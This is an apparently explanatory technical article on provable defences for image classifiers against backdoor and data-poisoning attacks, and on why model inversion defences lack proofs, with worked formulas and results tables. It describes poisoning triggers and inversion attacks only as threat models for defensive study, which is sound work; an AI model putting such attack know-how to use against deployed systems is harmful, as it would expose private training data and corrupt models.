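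Checking every perturbed input in the set is impossible, so each method uses a calculation instead. Interval propagation encloses the set in a box and passes the box through the network's layers. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the scores can move across the set. Smoothing needs only one vote, taken over noisy copies of the input at the set's centre. The result may be too cautious, but it holds for every input in the set.

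## How can training be proved resistant to backdoors?

The attacker behind the yellow glasses acts twice. They slip photos into the training set, and later someone wears the glasses in front of the camera. A certified radius for the finished network doesn't help, because the attacker has already influenced its weights. The proof has to cover the whole procedure $\mathcal J$, which takes a training set $D$ and a photo $x$, trains a network and returns a name. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) states the goal as

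$$\mathcal J(D',x')=\mathcal J(D,x)$$

for every $D'$ that differs from $D$ in at most $R$ records and every $x'$ within a distance $\rho$ of $x$. The number $R$ limits the tampering with the training set, known as poisoning, and $\rho$ limits the size of the trigger.

Many proofs cover poisoning alone. They hold the photo fixed and show that $\mathcal J(D',x')=\mathcal J(D,x')$. Given a photo of someone wearing the glasses, the camera therefore reports the same name as a network trained on clean data would. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, that stops a backdoor only if the trigger would fail without the poisoned data. Yellow frames probably wouldn't fool a clean network, but a trigger that is also an adversarial example would.

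The weaker guarantee's one advantage is that it holds for triggers of any size. A joint proof covers only triggers up to size $\rho$, and a pair of glasses used as a trigger changes a photo far more than smoothing can certify.

### Voting over separate parts of the training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave what they believed to be the first certificate against general poisoning, in which the attacker may insert, delete or alter any training records. Their method has three steps:

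1. A hash function assigns each training photo to one of $k$ partitions. For images, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. A separate network trains on each partition.
3. The networks vote on each new photo, and the class with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the class with the lower number.

Each photo's hash depends only on that photo, so inserting or deleting one photo can't move any other to a different partition. Levine and Feizi also sort the photos before training and fix the random seed, so that each network depends only on the contents of its partition.

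The proof is then a matter of counting. Suppose 50 networks vote on a photo, with 32 votes for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 8 for other animals. An inserted training photo lands in one partition, and the proof assumes the worst, namely that it gives the attacker complete control of that network. The attacker does best by turning a cat vote into a dog vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 11 corrupted partitions the vote is 21 to 21, and "cat" still wins if it has the lower class number. A twelfth changes the answer. If ties favoured "dog", the ensemble would tolerate only 10. In general, if $n_c$ networks vote for the winner $c$, the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the answer is

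$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ wins ties against $c$ and 0 otherwise.

Altering an existing photo counts twice, as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered photo may hash to a different partition. The same vote therefore tolerates 11 inserted photos but only 5 altered ones.

The certificate works even if the defender has only a training set that is already poisoned. If up to 11 changes to that set cannot alter the result of the vote, and the attacker made no more than 11, the clean set is within that range and would have given the same answer.

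The table gives Levine and Feizi's results from 2020. MNIST contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and GTSRB contains 39,209 photos of German traffic signs in 43 classes. "Certified changes" is the number of insertions or deletions at which the ensemble still classifies half of the test images correctly with a certificate. The last column is their training time per partition multiplied by the number of partitions, assuming a single graphics card.

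| Dataset | Partitions | Certified changes | Ensemble accuracy | Accuracy of one network | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 2.4 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 2.2 hours |

Nine changes amount to only 0.018% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos, and an attacker who adds a few dozen photos exceeds that limit. Using more partitions raises the number of changes that can be certified, which is at most $k/2$ for $k$ networks, but gives each network less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10 the resulting loss of accuracy outweighs the gain. With 1,000 partitions the ensemble is right only 44.52% of the time even without an attack.

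The firm with the door camera is in a worse position because it has only thirty photos of each employee. If it split them at random into 50 partitions, more than half of the networks would be trained without any photos of employee 12.

Levine and Feizi can certify against many more changes when the attacker can only change labels. The photos can then be trusted, so every network can learn from all of them without labels and use only the labels in its own partition. On CIFAR-10, this version certified against 392 changed labels with 89.02% accuracy, but it doesn't cover an attacker who adds photos of people in glasses.

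*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that small certificates may be unavoidable on hard tasks. According to the conjecture, if accurate prediction needs at least $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its networks learn from as few examples as any method could.

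### Adding noise to the training data

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to the training procedure. It adds random noise to every training photo, trains a network on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It also adds noise to the test photo, then classifies it by a vote among the networks. The worst-case argument for Gaussian smoothing also applies here if we treat the training set and the test photo as one long list of pixel values.

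Suppose the attacker moves $m$ training photos by at most $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ each and the test photo by at most $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$. The whole list then moves by at most $\sqrt{m\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}^2+\epsilon_{\text{test}}^2}$, and the prediction survives if

$$\sqrt{m\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}^2+\epsilon_{\text{test}}^2}<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and 95% of the votes, the right-hand side is 0.82. The certificate then covers 15 poisoned photos if every change has length 0.2, one if every change has length 0.5, and none if every change has length 1. Levine and Feizi complained in 2020 that the largest distance RAB had certified on a training set of 13,007 images of digits was 2, measured across the entire set.

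Subsampling helps far more than noise when the attacker controls few records. In bagging, each network trains on a small random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that this ordinary ensemble method resists poisoning without modification. If 60 of 60,000 photos are poisoned and each network trains on 100 photos, about 90.5% of the networks train on no poisoned photos. Even if the attacker controls the votes of all the other networks, no class's share of the vote can move by more than about 9.5 percentage points.

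BagFlip, a 2022 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, combines bagging with noise that randomly replaces individual pixel values and labels. Its certificates cover attacks that change a limited number of values by any amount, so they suit triggers such as a small, bright sticker. Rose and Oprea (2026) point out in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that BagFlip handles changed labels only if the number of possible pixel values equals the number of classes, because it uses the same noise for both.

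Rose and Oprea remove this restriction by allowing separate noise for training photos, labels and test photos on top of bagging. The difficulty is that bagging $k$ photos from $n$ gives $n^k$ possible samples, far too many for the usual worst-case test. Their solution is to group the samples by the number $s$ of poisoned photos they contain, and bound how much the attack can change each group. For Gaussian noise, the simplest version of their bound is

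$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\binom{k}{s}\Big(\frac mn\Big)^{s}\Big(1-\frac mn\Big)^{k-s}\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}^2+\epsilon_{\text{test}}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the most that any class's share of the vote can change. The first part of each term is the probability of drawing $s$ poisoned photos, and the bracket is the greatest effect they can have together with the trigger.

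For the same 60 poisoned photos, with $\sigma=0.5$ and every change of length 0.25, the trigger alone could move the vote by 19.7 percentage points. Adding the poisoned photos raises this only to 20.5, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 41 points. Without subsampling, all 60 poisoned photos are used in every training run, and the bound rises to about 95 points, which is too large to certify any prediction.

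Their experiments show the same contrast. They used a dataset containing only the digits 1 and 7, and an attacker who leaves the labels correct but can change both training and test images by a length of up to 1. Their method keeps over 45% certified accuracy when the attacker controls 2% of the training set, or about 260 images, while RAB's certificates become trivial beyond 0.5%.

This protection takes a lot of computation, as Rose and Oprea train 10,000 networks for the digit datasets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. It also weakens quickly as the changes get larger. On full MNIST without a trigger, adding noise helps a lot if each training image may change by a distance of 1, but at a distance of 2 it is barely better than bagging alone. Randomly changing labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes, because the network has only the labels to learn from.

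### Differentially private training as a certificate

With bagging, most networks never train on the poisoned photos. DP-SGD does train on them, but limits how much they can change the distribution of the trained weights. The training data affect predictions only through the weights, so the poisoned photos can't change the probabilities of the predictions much either.

Suppose the firm trains many networks with fresh noise each time and lets them vote. If training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private with a negligible $\delta$, group privacy lets $R$ changed records alter any vote share by a factor of at most $e^{R\varepsilon}$. As in PixelDP's proof, the leader's share $p_A$ may fall while the runner-up's share $p_B$ rises, so the answer is safe if

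$$p_A>e^{2R\varepsilon}\,p_B$$

For a vote of 90% to 10%, this certifies the result against up to 10 changed records at $\varepsilon=0.1$ but only one at $\varepsilon=1$. The certificate covers the vote over many training runs, while a single network from one run is guaranteed only a minimum probability of giving the right answer.

According to Rose and Oprea, Ma and colleagues used differential privacy in 2019 to certify a model's overall accuracy under poisoning, and Liu and colleagues extended this to individual predictions in 2023. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* found an error in the 2023 proof, which assumed that $r$ poisoned photos could shift the summed gradient by at most one clipping length. That is the limit for a single photo, and $r$ photos in the same batch can shift it by up to $r$ clipping lengths. The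 corrected proof divides the noise level by $r$, which makes the certificates weaker.

### One certificate for training and test noise

The paper's main contribution is a way to get the strength of smoothing proofs from calculations that privacy researchers already use. For every $\varepsilon$, a private procedure has a smallest $\delta(\varepsilon)$ for which the privacy definition holds, and the curve of these $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs is its privacy profile.

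Rearranging the definition turns the curve into a certificate. If the leading class has at least a share $p_1$ of the vote before the attack, its share afterwards is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon))$. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, including negative values, so the prover picks the one that gives the highest bound. Applying the same step to the votes that do *not* go to the runner-up, whose share is at most $p_2$, limits how far the runner-up can rise. The answer cannot change if

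$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)>1$$

PixelDP certified a much smaller radius than Cohen and colleagues did because it used a single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$. The condition above gives the same radius as theirs when it uses the whole privacy profile of Gaussian noise.

The words "primal" and "dual" refer to two descriptions of the same curve. A smoothing proof depends on how well a tester could tell clean training from poisoned training. For each rate of false alarms there is a lowest possible rate of misses, and plotting one against the other gives a convex curve. The primal view, which smoothing uses, describes the curve by its points. The dual view describes it by the straight lines that touch it from below, which the privacy profile supplies.

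The lines are much easier to work with when a procedure has many random steps. For each step, privacy accounting uses the log of the ratio of an outcome's probability on one dataset to its probability on the other. These logs add up over independent steps, so a computer can combine their distributions numerically. This works even if the steps use different kinds of noise, and noise on the test photo counts as another step.

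#### Partition voting with a noisy test photo

For partition voting, the paper treats the choice of a random partition as the random step. If $R$ of the $N$ partitions are poisoned, a randomly chosen one is poisoned with probability $R/N$, and the proof concedes those cases to the attacker. In the remaining cases only the trigger matters. If noise on the test photo has the profile $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$, the combined profile is

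$$\delta_c(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\Big(1-\frac RN\Big)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

Suppose 50 networks vote on copies of a photo with added noise of $\sigma=0.5$, and 80% of all votes go to one class. Without a trigger, that class keeps a majority after 14 insertions. If the attacker may also add a trigger of length 0.2, the certificate covers 9 insertions.

The formula assumes that each change affects one partition, and the paper applies it to substitutions as well as insertions and deletions. But with Levine and Feizi's hash, replacing a photo can affect two partitions, so each replacement should count as two changes.

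This kind of certificate doesn't make the networks private. With 50 partitions, changing one record gives $\delta=0.02$, however large $\varepsilon$ is. That is harmless in a vote, but as a privacy guarantee it allows a 2% chance of revealing the record completely. In DP-SGD, by contrast, the noise that limits a poisoned photo's influence on the weights also limits what the weights reveal about a clean one.

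#### DP-SGD with a noisy test photo

For DP-SGD, the analysis depends on how many of the attacker's records land in each batch. If each record enters with probability $\gamma$ and the attacker has added $r_+$ records and removed $r_-$, the number taking part follows a binomial distribution, and each one can shift the noisy sum by one clipping length. The proof covers each combination with $r_++r_-=R$ separately and keeps the worst result. This takes $R+1$ calculations but gives a stronger certificate than one curve covering all the combinations. For additions and removals, no proof that uses only the vote shares can give a stronger one.

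The experiments start with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, and use DP-SGD to train it further on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with noise level 3 and batches of 128 images. One set of tests covers poisoning alone, and another also allows a change to the test image. The comparison is with partition ensembles that have between 100 and 200 partitions.

The paper plots certified accuracy as curves and does not give numerical values. For poisoning alone, it reports that its analysis certifies more than the earlier differential privacy analysis of DP-SGD. For joint attacks, it presents the curves as evidence that the certificates work on both datasets for several trigger sizes. Certified accuracy falls as training runs for more epochs, because the poisoned records can influence the weights again at each step.

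One of the paper's approximations gives a rough idea of the numbers involved. At these settings, each DP-SGD step behaves much like a step in which every record takes part but the noise level is $\sigma/\gamma$, which is about 1,172 for CIFAR-10. Eight epochs take 3,125 steps, so $R$ changed records shift the whole training run by about

$$\frac{R\sqrt{3125}}{1172}\approx0.048R$$

standard deviations. A test photo with 95% of the votes would then tolerate about 34 inserted or deleted records. If the vote stayed at 95% with test noise of $\sigma=0.5$, allowing a trigger of length 0.2 would lower this to 33. That is more than the 9 changes that Levine and Feizi certified for the median CIFAR-10 photo in 2020, but the comparison is generous to DP-SGD because it assumes a lopsided vote and a network with ImageNet training.

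The certificate also doesn't protect the ImageNet training. It covers changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, but not a backdoor that an attacker planted in the original ResNet-18.

Estimating the vote shares again requires training many networks, each with a complete DP-SGD run, although the firm could do these runs in advance and in parallel.

### Bounding every network that training could produce

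*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single ordinary network, without voting, by computing bounds that contain every set of weights training could have reached under any allowed change to the data. This applies bound propagation to training steps as well as layers.

The method starts with the network's known initial weights. At each step, it computes an interval for every gradient, allowing for all the weights still possible and any permitted poisoning of the current batch, then updates the limits on the weights. After the last step, these limits define a set $\Theta$ that contains all the final weights the attacker could have caused. If the prediction for a photo is the same for all weights in $\Theta$, no permitted poisoning can change it. A backdoor certificate would also require the prediction to stay the same for every change to the photo within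 the trigger limit.

The attacker may know everything about the training process and may remove records, replace them, or alter them within a set distance. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate stay the same. Under these assumptions, the certificate is deterministic, so it has no sampling error.

A model with one weight shows why this is hard. Let the model predict $wx$, start at $w=0$, and train on two examples with $x=1$ and label 1, using squared error (halved) and a learning rate of 0.5. The attacker may change one label to anything between 0 and 2. The average label $t$ then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and each training step is

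$$w_{\text{new}}=w-0.5\,(w-t)$$

After one step, $w$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. After two steps, the true range is 0.375 to 1.125, but interval arithmetic gives 0.125 to 1.375 because it treats the two appearances of $w$ in the formula as if they could take different values. The true range never becomes wider than 1, but the computed range is about 57 wide after ten steps, and training a real network can take thousands of steps.

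Sosnin and colleagues therefore also consider more precise descriptions of the reachable weights. Polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, can represent how weights depend on each other, but each step requires solving a set of optimisation problems. Mixed-integer programming, which combines ordinary equations with yes-or-no variables for each ReLU, can describe the training steps exactly, though the resulting problems are NP-hard.

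*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) applies this exact approach to standard training. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a vulnerable prediction as safe, and complete, meaning it certifies every safe one. Interval bounds are only sound, so they can fail to certify a safe prediction.

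## Why do current model inversion defences carry no proof?

Fang and colleagues review more than 130 papers on model inversion, published up to April 2026, and conclude that current defences lack certified guarantees like those available against adversarial examples and backdoors. This is true of most defences, but a few add differentially private noise, which can come with a proof, and one, Stealthy Shield Defense, comes with a different kind of theorem.

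Current model inversion defences carry no proof partly because of the goal researchers set. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues define the defender's task as training a model that raises a given attack's reconstruction error and still classifies well. A defence can fully meet that definition and still fail against another attack, whereas a certificate has to hold against every attack.

For the firm with the door camera, a proof would have to show that what the defence changes (the training loss, some of the weights or the returned scores) limits how accurately anyone could reconstruct employee 12's face. The arguments for current defences fall short of showing this, at different steps.

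### Penalising what the output reveals about the photo

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, start from the observation that attackers exploit the correlation between a network's inputs and outputs. Their defence, MID, adds a penalty for that correlation to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]+\lambda\,I(X;\hat Y)$$

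Here $X$ is a random photo, $Y$ the correct name and $\hat Y$ the network's output. The mutual information $I(X;\hat Y)$ measures how much the output reveals about the photo on average. If this were zero, the camera would respond in the same way to everyone and be useless, so $\lambda$ sets a compromise between limiting what the output reveals and keeping the camera useful.

Nobody can compute $I(X;\hat Y)$ for a face recognition network, because that would require the joint distribution of photos and outputs. Wang and colleagues therefore make one hidden layer random. For each photo, the layer draws its values $Z$ from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ depend on the photo. The output depends on the photo only through $Z$, so $I(X;\hat Y)\le I(X;Z)$. A variational method then replaces $I(X;Z)$ with a formula that *Rank Matters* (2024) writes out. For each value in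 the layer, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big)$$

This is zero only when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, which means that the value is pure noise whatever the photo shows.

Both replacements are sound. The penalty, averaged over the whole population of photos, is never smaller than $I(X;\hat Y)$. Training only estimates this average from the training photos, but one could check the estimate on fresh photos. The larger problems come after this step.

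One problem with mutual information is that it averages over people, so it can be small even when one person is completely exposed. Suppose employee 12 appears in one query out of 1,000, and the output for that query identifies the exact photo from a billion equally likely possibilities. For everyone else, the network returns the same uninformative answer. The output reveals about 30 bits for employee 12 and almost none otherwise, so the mutual information is only about 0.03 bits.

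The other problem is that $X$ and $\hat Y$ are a query and its answer, but an attacker who steals the phone has the weights $\theta$, not the answers to private queries. Training computed $\theta$ from the dataset $D$, so a proof would have to limit what $\theta$ reveals about $D$. Suppose a network had spare weights that stored photo 17 without affecting any output. The penalty would be the same with or without the stored photo, yet anyone with the weights could read it. Fang and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which tampered training code hides private data in a model's parameters. Ordinary training does nothing so blatant, but a theorem that a small penalty implies a small leak would have to rule this case out.

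Wang and colleagues define model inversion formally as a game. A server trains a classifier, draws a person from the population, and gives the attacker the classifier and that person's label. The attacker wins by guessing a chosen property of the person's photo, such as hair colour. Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about this game, but both concern differential privacy rather than the mutual information penalty that MID uses. They concede in their conclusion that MID does not prevent the attack and is only meant to give a better compromise between privacy and accuracy.

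### Penalising dependence inside the network

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, point out that a classifier has to make its output depend on its input, so a penalty on that dependence works against the training. In their test of such a penalty, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 20 cut a face recogniser's accuracy from about 85% to 0.15%. Their own defence, BiDO, acts on the hidden layers $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$ instead:

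$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda_x\sum_{j}d(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\sum_{j}d(Z_j,Y)$$

The first sum discourages the layers from carrying details of the photo, and the second rewards them for carrying the name. Peng and colleagues try two measures of dependence $d$. The one that worked better is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which converts both variables into long lists of nonlinear features and measures how strongly the two lists vary together:

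$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)=\big\|\,\mathbb E[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top]-\mathbb E[\phi(X)]\,\mathbb E[\psi(Z)]^\top\big\|^2$$

With suitable features $\phi$ and $\psi$, HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. An HSIC of zero between the layer and the query would give a guarantee, because the layer would carry no information about the query, but the network then couldn't recognise anyone. When Peng and colleagues removed the reward for keeping information about the person's name in the layer, attack accuracy fell to 0.67% and the classifier's accuracy to 0.83%.

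A useful network has an HSIC above zero, and how far above depends on the features the designer picked. An HSIC of 0.01 can't by itself be converted into a number of wrong pixels or a chance of recognising employee 12. The value is also uncertain, because the training program estimates it from one small batch of photos at a time.

Peng and colleagues' results show that BiDO's HSIC penalty is only loosely related to how much private information an attack can recover. They attacked the same BiDO classifier, trained on CelebA, with GMI, Zhang and colleagues' original GAN attack, and with KED-MI, a successor that uses the target network to help train the GAN. GMI reached an attack accuracy of 6.5% and KED-MI reached 46.5%, even though the classifier's HSIC was the same in both tests.

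Researchers also disagree about why such penalties help. Fang and colleagues describe a 2026 defence, AT-AT, whose designers argue that existing defences work by accident. On their account, the defences push the network to rely on faint patterns that people cannot see, which an attacker's reconstructed face then fails to show in any recognisable form. AT-AT does this on purpose by adding a second term to the loss:

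$$\mathcal L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y^*)$$

Here $\delta$ is an adversarial pattern that pushes the prediction towards a randomly chosen wrong label $y^*$. The network therefore learns to change its prediction in response to adversarial examples, whereas a certified radius requires the prediction to stay the same under every perturbation within that radius.

### Freezing layers trained on public photos

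TL-DMI, a defence based on transfer learning, limits which weights private photos can influence. The firm first trains the network on public photos, then freezes the early layers and trains only the last few on photos of its employees. The choice of which layers to freeze was based on measurements of Fisher information, which here indicates how strongly each layer's weights affect a task. The early layers mattered more for inversion and the last layers more for classification.

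Part of this argument amounts to a proof. No private photos were used to train the frozen weights, so those weights can't reveal any, provided that the public dataset contains no photos of employees and the firm didn't use private photos to choose among public models. None of the other training penalties or design changes discussed here supports such a definite claim about the weights.

The last layers still learn from the private photos, though, and the attacker has those layers too. A certificate would need to limit what they reveal about the photos. The Fisher measurement only indicates which layers help inversion most, and the remaining layers may be enough for an attack to succeed. In *Stealthy Shield Defense*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) froze half the layers of a network trained on FaceScrub and attacked it with LOKT, a label-only method. The attack accuracy was 91.6%, compared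 with 90.2% for an undefended network.

### Making the search harder

Several defences try to spoil the attacker's search for a face. Negative label smoothing does so by changing the scores that the network aims for in training. Ordinary training aims for a score of 1 for the correct name and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing with factor $\alpha$ and $C$ classes changes this target to

$$y^{\text{LS}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{C}$$

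With 1,000 employees and $\alpha=0.1$, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct name and 0.0001 for each other name. Positive smoothing can increase leakage, so the defence uses a negative factor. At $\alpha=-0.05$, the targets are 1.04995 and −0.00005. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the network can't reach these targets, and training keeps pushing the wrong names' scores towards zero. Zhou and colleagues explain in their survey that the network then stays highly confident far from its decision boundaries, and the attacker's search tends to settle on images unlike the private photos.

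A proof would have to replace "tends to" with a guarantee. The generator can still produce a good likeness of employee 12, and the argument doesn't rule out an attacker reaching it with a different loss or starting point.

RoLSS, a change to the network's design, targets the gradients instead. Many image networks contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output:

$$z_{i+1}=\text{block}_i(z_i)+k\,z_i$$

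An ordinary skip connection has $k=1$, and RoLSS sets $k=0$ in the last stage of the network. Suppose each of three blocks multiplies a gradient by 0.1. With skip connections, the gradient is multiplied by $1.1^3$, or about 1.33, as it passes back through the blocks. Without them, it is multiplied by 0.001. In this one-dimensional example, the attacker could scale the gradient up again. In a real network, the gradient may also lose its direction, which makes gradient descent harder. But this only hinders attacks that search by gradient descent, and the information may still be in the model. According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, RoLSS lowered attack accuracy on one FaceScrub network from 83.0% to 58.7%, while the network's own accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.4%.

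A result from Fang and colleagues complicates this explanation. RepVGG networks are trained with skip connections, which are then merged into ordinary layers. The merged network has no skip connections, yet it still resists inversion poorly. Inversion depends on the function the network has learned, and the merge preserves that function's output for every input, so the attacker can follow the same gradients as before.

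LoFt, the method from *Rank Matters*, compresses the features into a much shorter list of numbers before the final classification and passes them through tanh. For large inputs tanh is almost flat (its slope at 3 is about 0.01), which again weakens the attacker's gradients. The shorter list is meant to carry less information, but its length doesn't guarantee this, since a single 32-bit number has more than four billion possible values, enough to give each of the firm's 30,000 training photos its own code. The protection also depends on the chosen length. On FaceScrub, the survey by Zhou and colleagues reports attack accuracies of 82.2% without LoFt and 13.0% with it, but 77.8% when the list has 512 numbers.

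Trap-MID uses a backdoor as a decoy. The firm adds a trigger to some of its training photos, so that the network associates the trigger with the employees' names. The attacker's search then finds the trigger, which raises the score more easily than a real face does. A related defence trains the network on generated faces so that inversion produces misleading ones, but Zhou and colleagues note in their survey that it protects only one class. Certifying a decoy would require a proof that every search leads to the decoy, even when the attacker knows about the trigger and penalises it.

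Even existing attacks can give very different results on the same defended network. The table shows attack accuracy in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments with one type of network on FaceScrub. The attacker sees all confidence scores in Mirror and C2FMI, but only the predicted name in BREP and LOKT.

| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Mirror | C2FMI | BREP | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 55.2% | 19.6% | 50.6% | 90.2% |
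| MID | 95.5% | 38.0% | 0.2% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| BiDO | 95.3% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 33.6% | 82.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | 95.6% | 45.8% | 13.6% | 36.0% | 84.8% |
| TL-DMI | 95.8% | 39.2% | 7.0% | 30.4% | 91.6% |
| Stealthy Shield Defense | 97.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

LOKT succeeds 61.8% of the time against a network defended with MID, even though it receives less information from the network than C2FMI does. Testing with C2FMI alone would suggest that MID had almost eliminated the leak. LOKT trains its own substitute networks on the target's answers and then inverts those. Because it never needs the target's gradients, weakening them does not directly stop it.

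The percentages also depend on the evaluation classifier that judges the reconstructions. It is 99.3% accurate on real FaceScrub photos, but reconstructions aren't real photos. Zhou and colleagues warn in their survey that false positives and unfamiliar images can make recovery look better than it is. The classifier could also pick someone else when a colleague would recognise employee 12. Proving a bound on attack accuracy would therefore mean proving something about the evaluation classifier, which is a poor substitute for a definition of likeness.

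### Changing the returned scores

A firm that keeps its network on a server can defend it by altering the network's answers without changing its weights. Such defences can't help if the attacker has the weights, because the attacker can run the network without the alteration.

A purifier $P$ is a small network that rewrites the confidence scores before the system returns them. Its designers train it against a decoder $M$, which plays the attacker and tries to turn the rewritten scores back into photos. The purifier minimises

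$$\|P(f_\theta(x))-f_\theta(x)\|_2^2+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(P(f_\theta(x)),\arg\max f_\theta(x)\big)-\lambda_2\,\|M(P(f_\theta(x)))-x\|_2^2$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, the second (a cross-entropy loss) preserves the predicted name, and the third rewards the purifier when the decoder's picture is wrong. In one FaceScrub experiment reported in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, purification raised the decoder's error from 0.0114 to 0.0448 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.4%.

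A certificate must prove that even the best possible decoder has a large error, which requires a lower bound on that error. Training one decoder gives only an upper bound, because the best decoder does at least as well. More training or a larger decoder might reduce the measured error, and the purifier's loss gives no information about how far.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, try to corrupt the attacker's decoder during training. Their system makes small changes to the returned scores, so that anyone who trains on the scores and photos ends up with a bad decoder. Finding the best changes is a nested optimisation problem, because testing each candidate change requires retraining the attacker's decoder. That takes too much computation, so they adapt an approximate method from research on poisoning attacks.

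The same paper does give a formal definition, under which an attack with decoder $M$ succeeds if its average reconstruction error over the private training photos is at most a threshold $\gamma$. The average again hides how well individual photos are reconstructed. If a decoder rebuilds one photo in ten perfectly and has an error of 0.05 on the others, its average error is 0.045. With $\gamma=0.04$, the attack counts as a failure even though it exposes a tenth of the photos. The definition also covers only one particular decoder, so making that decoder fail doesn't rule out a successful attack with another.

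### What Stealthy Shield Defense proves

Zhuang and colleagues' defence is the one that comes closest to presenting a theorem about inversion. It alters the scores to reduce the conditional mutual information $I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)$, which measures how much the output reveals about the photo to someone who already knows whose photo it is. The theorem states that

$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=I(X;\hat Y)-I(\hat Y;Y)$$

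The theorem is correct. The network receives only the photo as input, not the correct name, so once the photo is known, the name adds nothing to what we can predict about the output. The photo and the name together therefore give $I(X;\hat Y)$ of information about the output. This total is also the information the name gives plus what the photo adds once the name is known, $I(\hat Y;Y)+I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)$. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the theorem.

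Reducing the left-hand side does not guarantee both of the effects that Zhuang and colleagues infer from it, a lower $I(X;\hat Y)$, which they associate with resistance to inversion, and a higher $I(\hat Y;Y)$, which keeps the classifier useful. Their abstract calls this a theoretical guarantee of effectiveness, but the difference can also shrink when both terms rise, as long as the second rises more.

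The conditional mutual information does not determine $I(X;\hat Y)$. For example, one camera might always answer "employee 1", while another always gives the correct name with complete certainty. The conditional mutual information is exactly zero for both, but $I(X;\hat Y)$ is zero for the first camera and about 10 bits for the second, assuming that all 1,000 employees appear equally often.

The perfect camera is also a problem for any claim about inversion, because label-only attacks work on correct names. The undefended FaceScrub network in the table is close to this case, recognising 530 people with 98.2% accuracy. If it returns only the top name, Fano's inequality, a standard result linking error rates to uncertainty, limits the conditional mutual information to about 0.29 bits, compared with the 9 bits needed to identify one of 530 people. The label-only attack LOKT still reached an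 attack accuracy of 90.2%.

If the conditional mutual information is zero, someone who intercepts the output for a visitor's photo, and knows that the visitor is employee 12, can't learn anything more about that photo, such as the shirt or the haircut. That would protect the query, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from sending thousands of generated faces to the camera and keeping those it classifies as employee 12. The theorem doesn't cover this attack because its $X$ is a photo from the private distribution, and the attacker's queries come from a different one.

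The defence doesn't bring the quantity to zero anyway. For each photo, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It draws a name $y$ at random, favouring names with high scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them.
2. It looks up $q_y$, the average list of scores for that person's photos in a validation set.
3. It replaces the scores $f_\theta(x)$ with a new list $p$ that is as close as possible to $q_y$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while obeying

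$$\|p-f_\theta(x)\|_1\le\epsilon\,H\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

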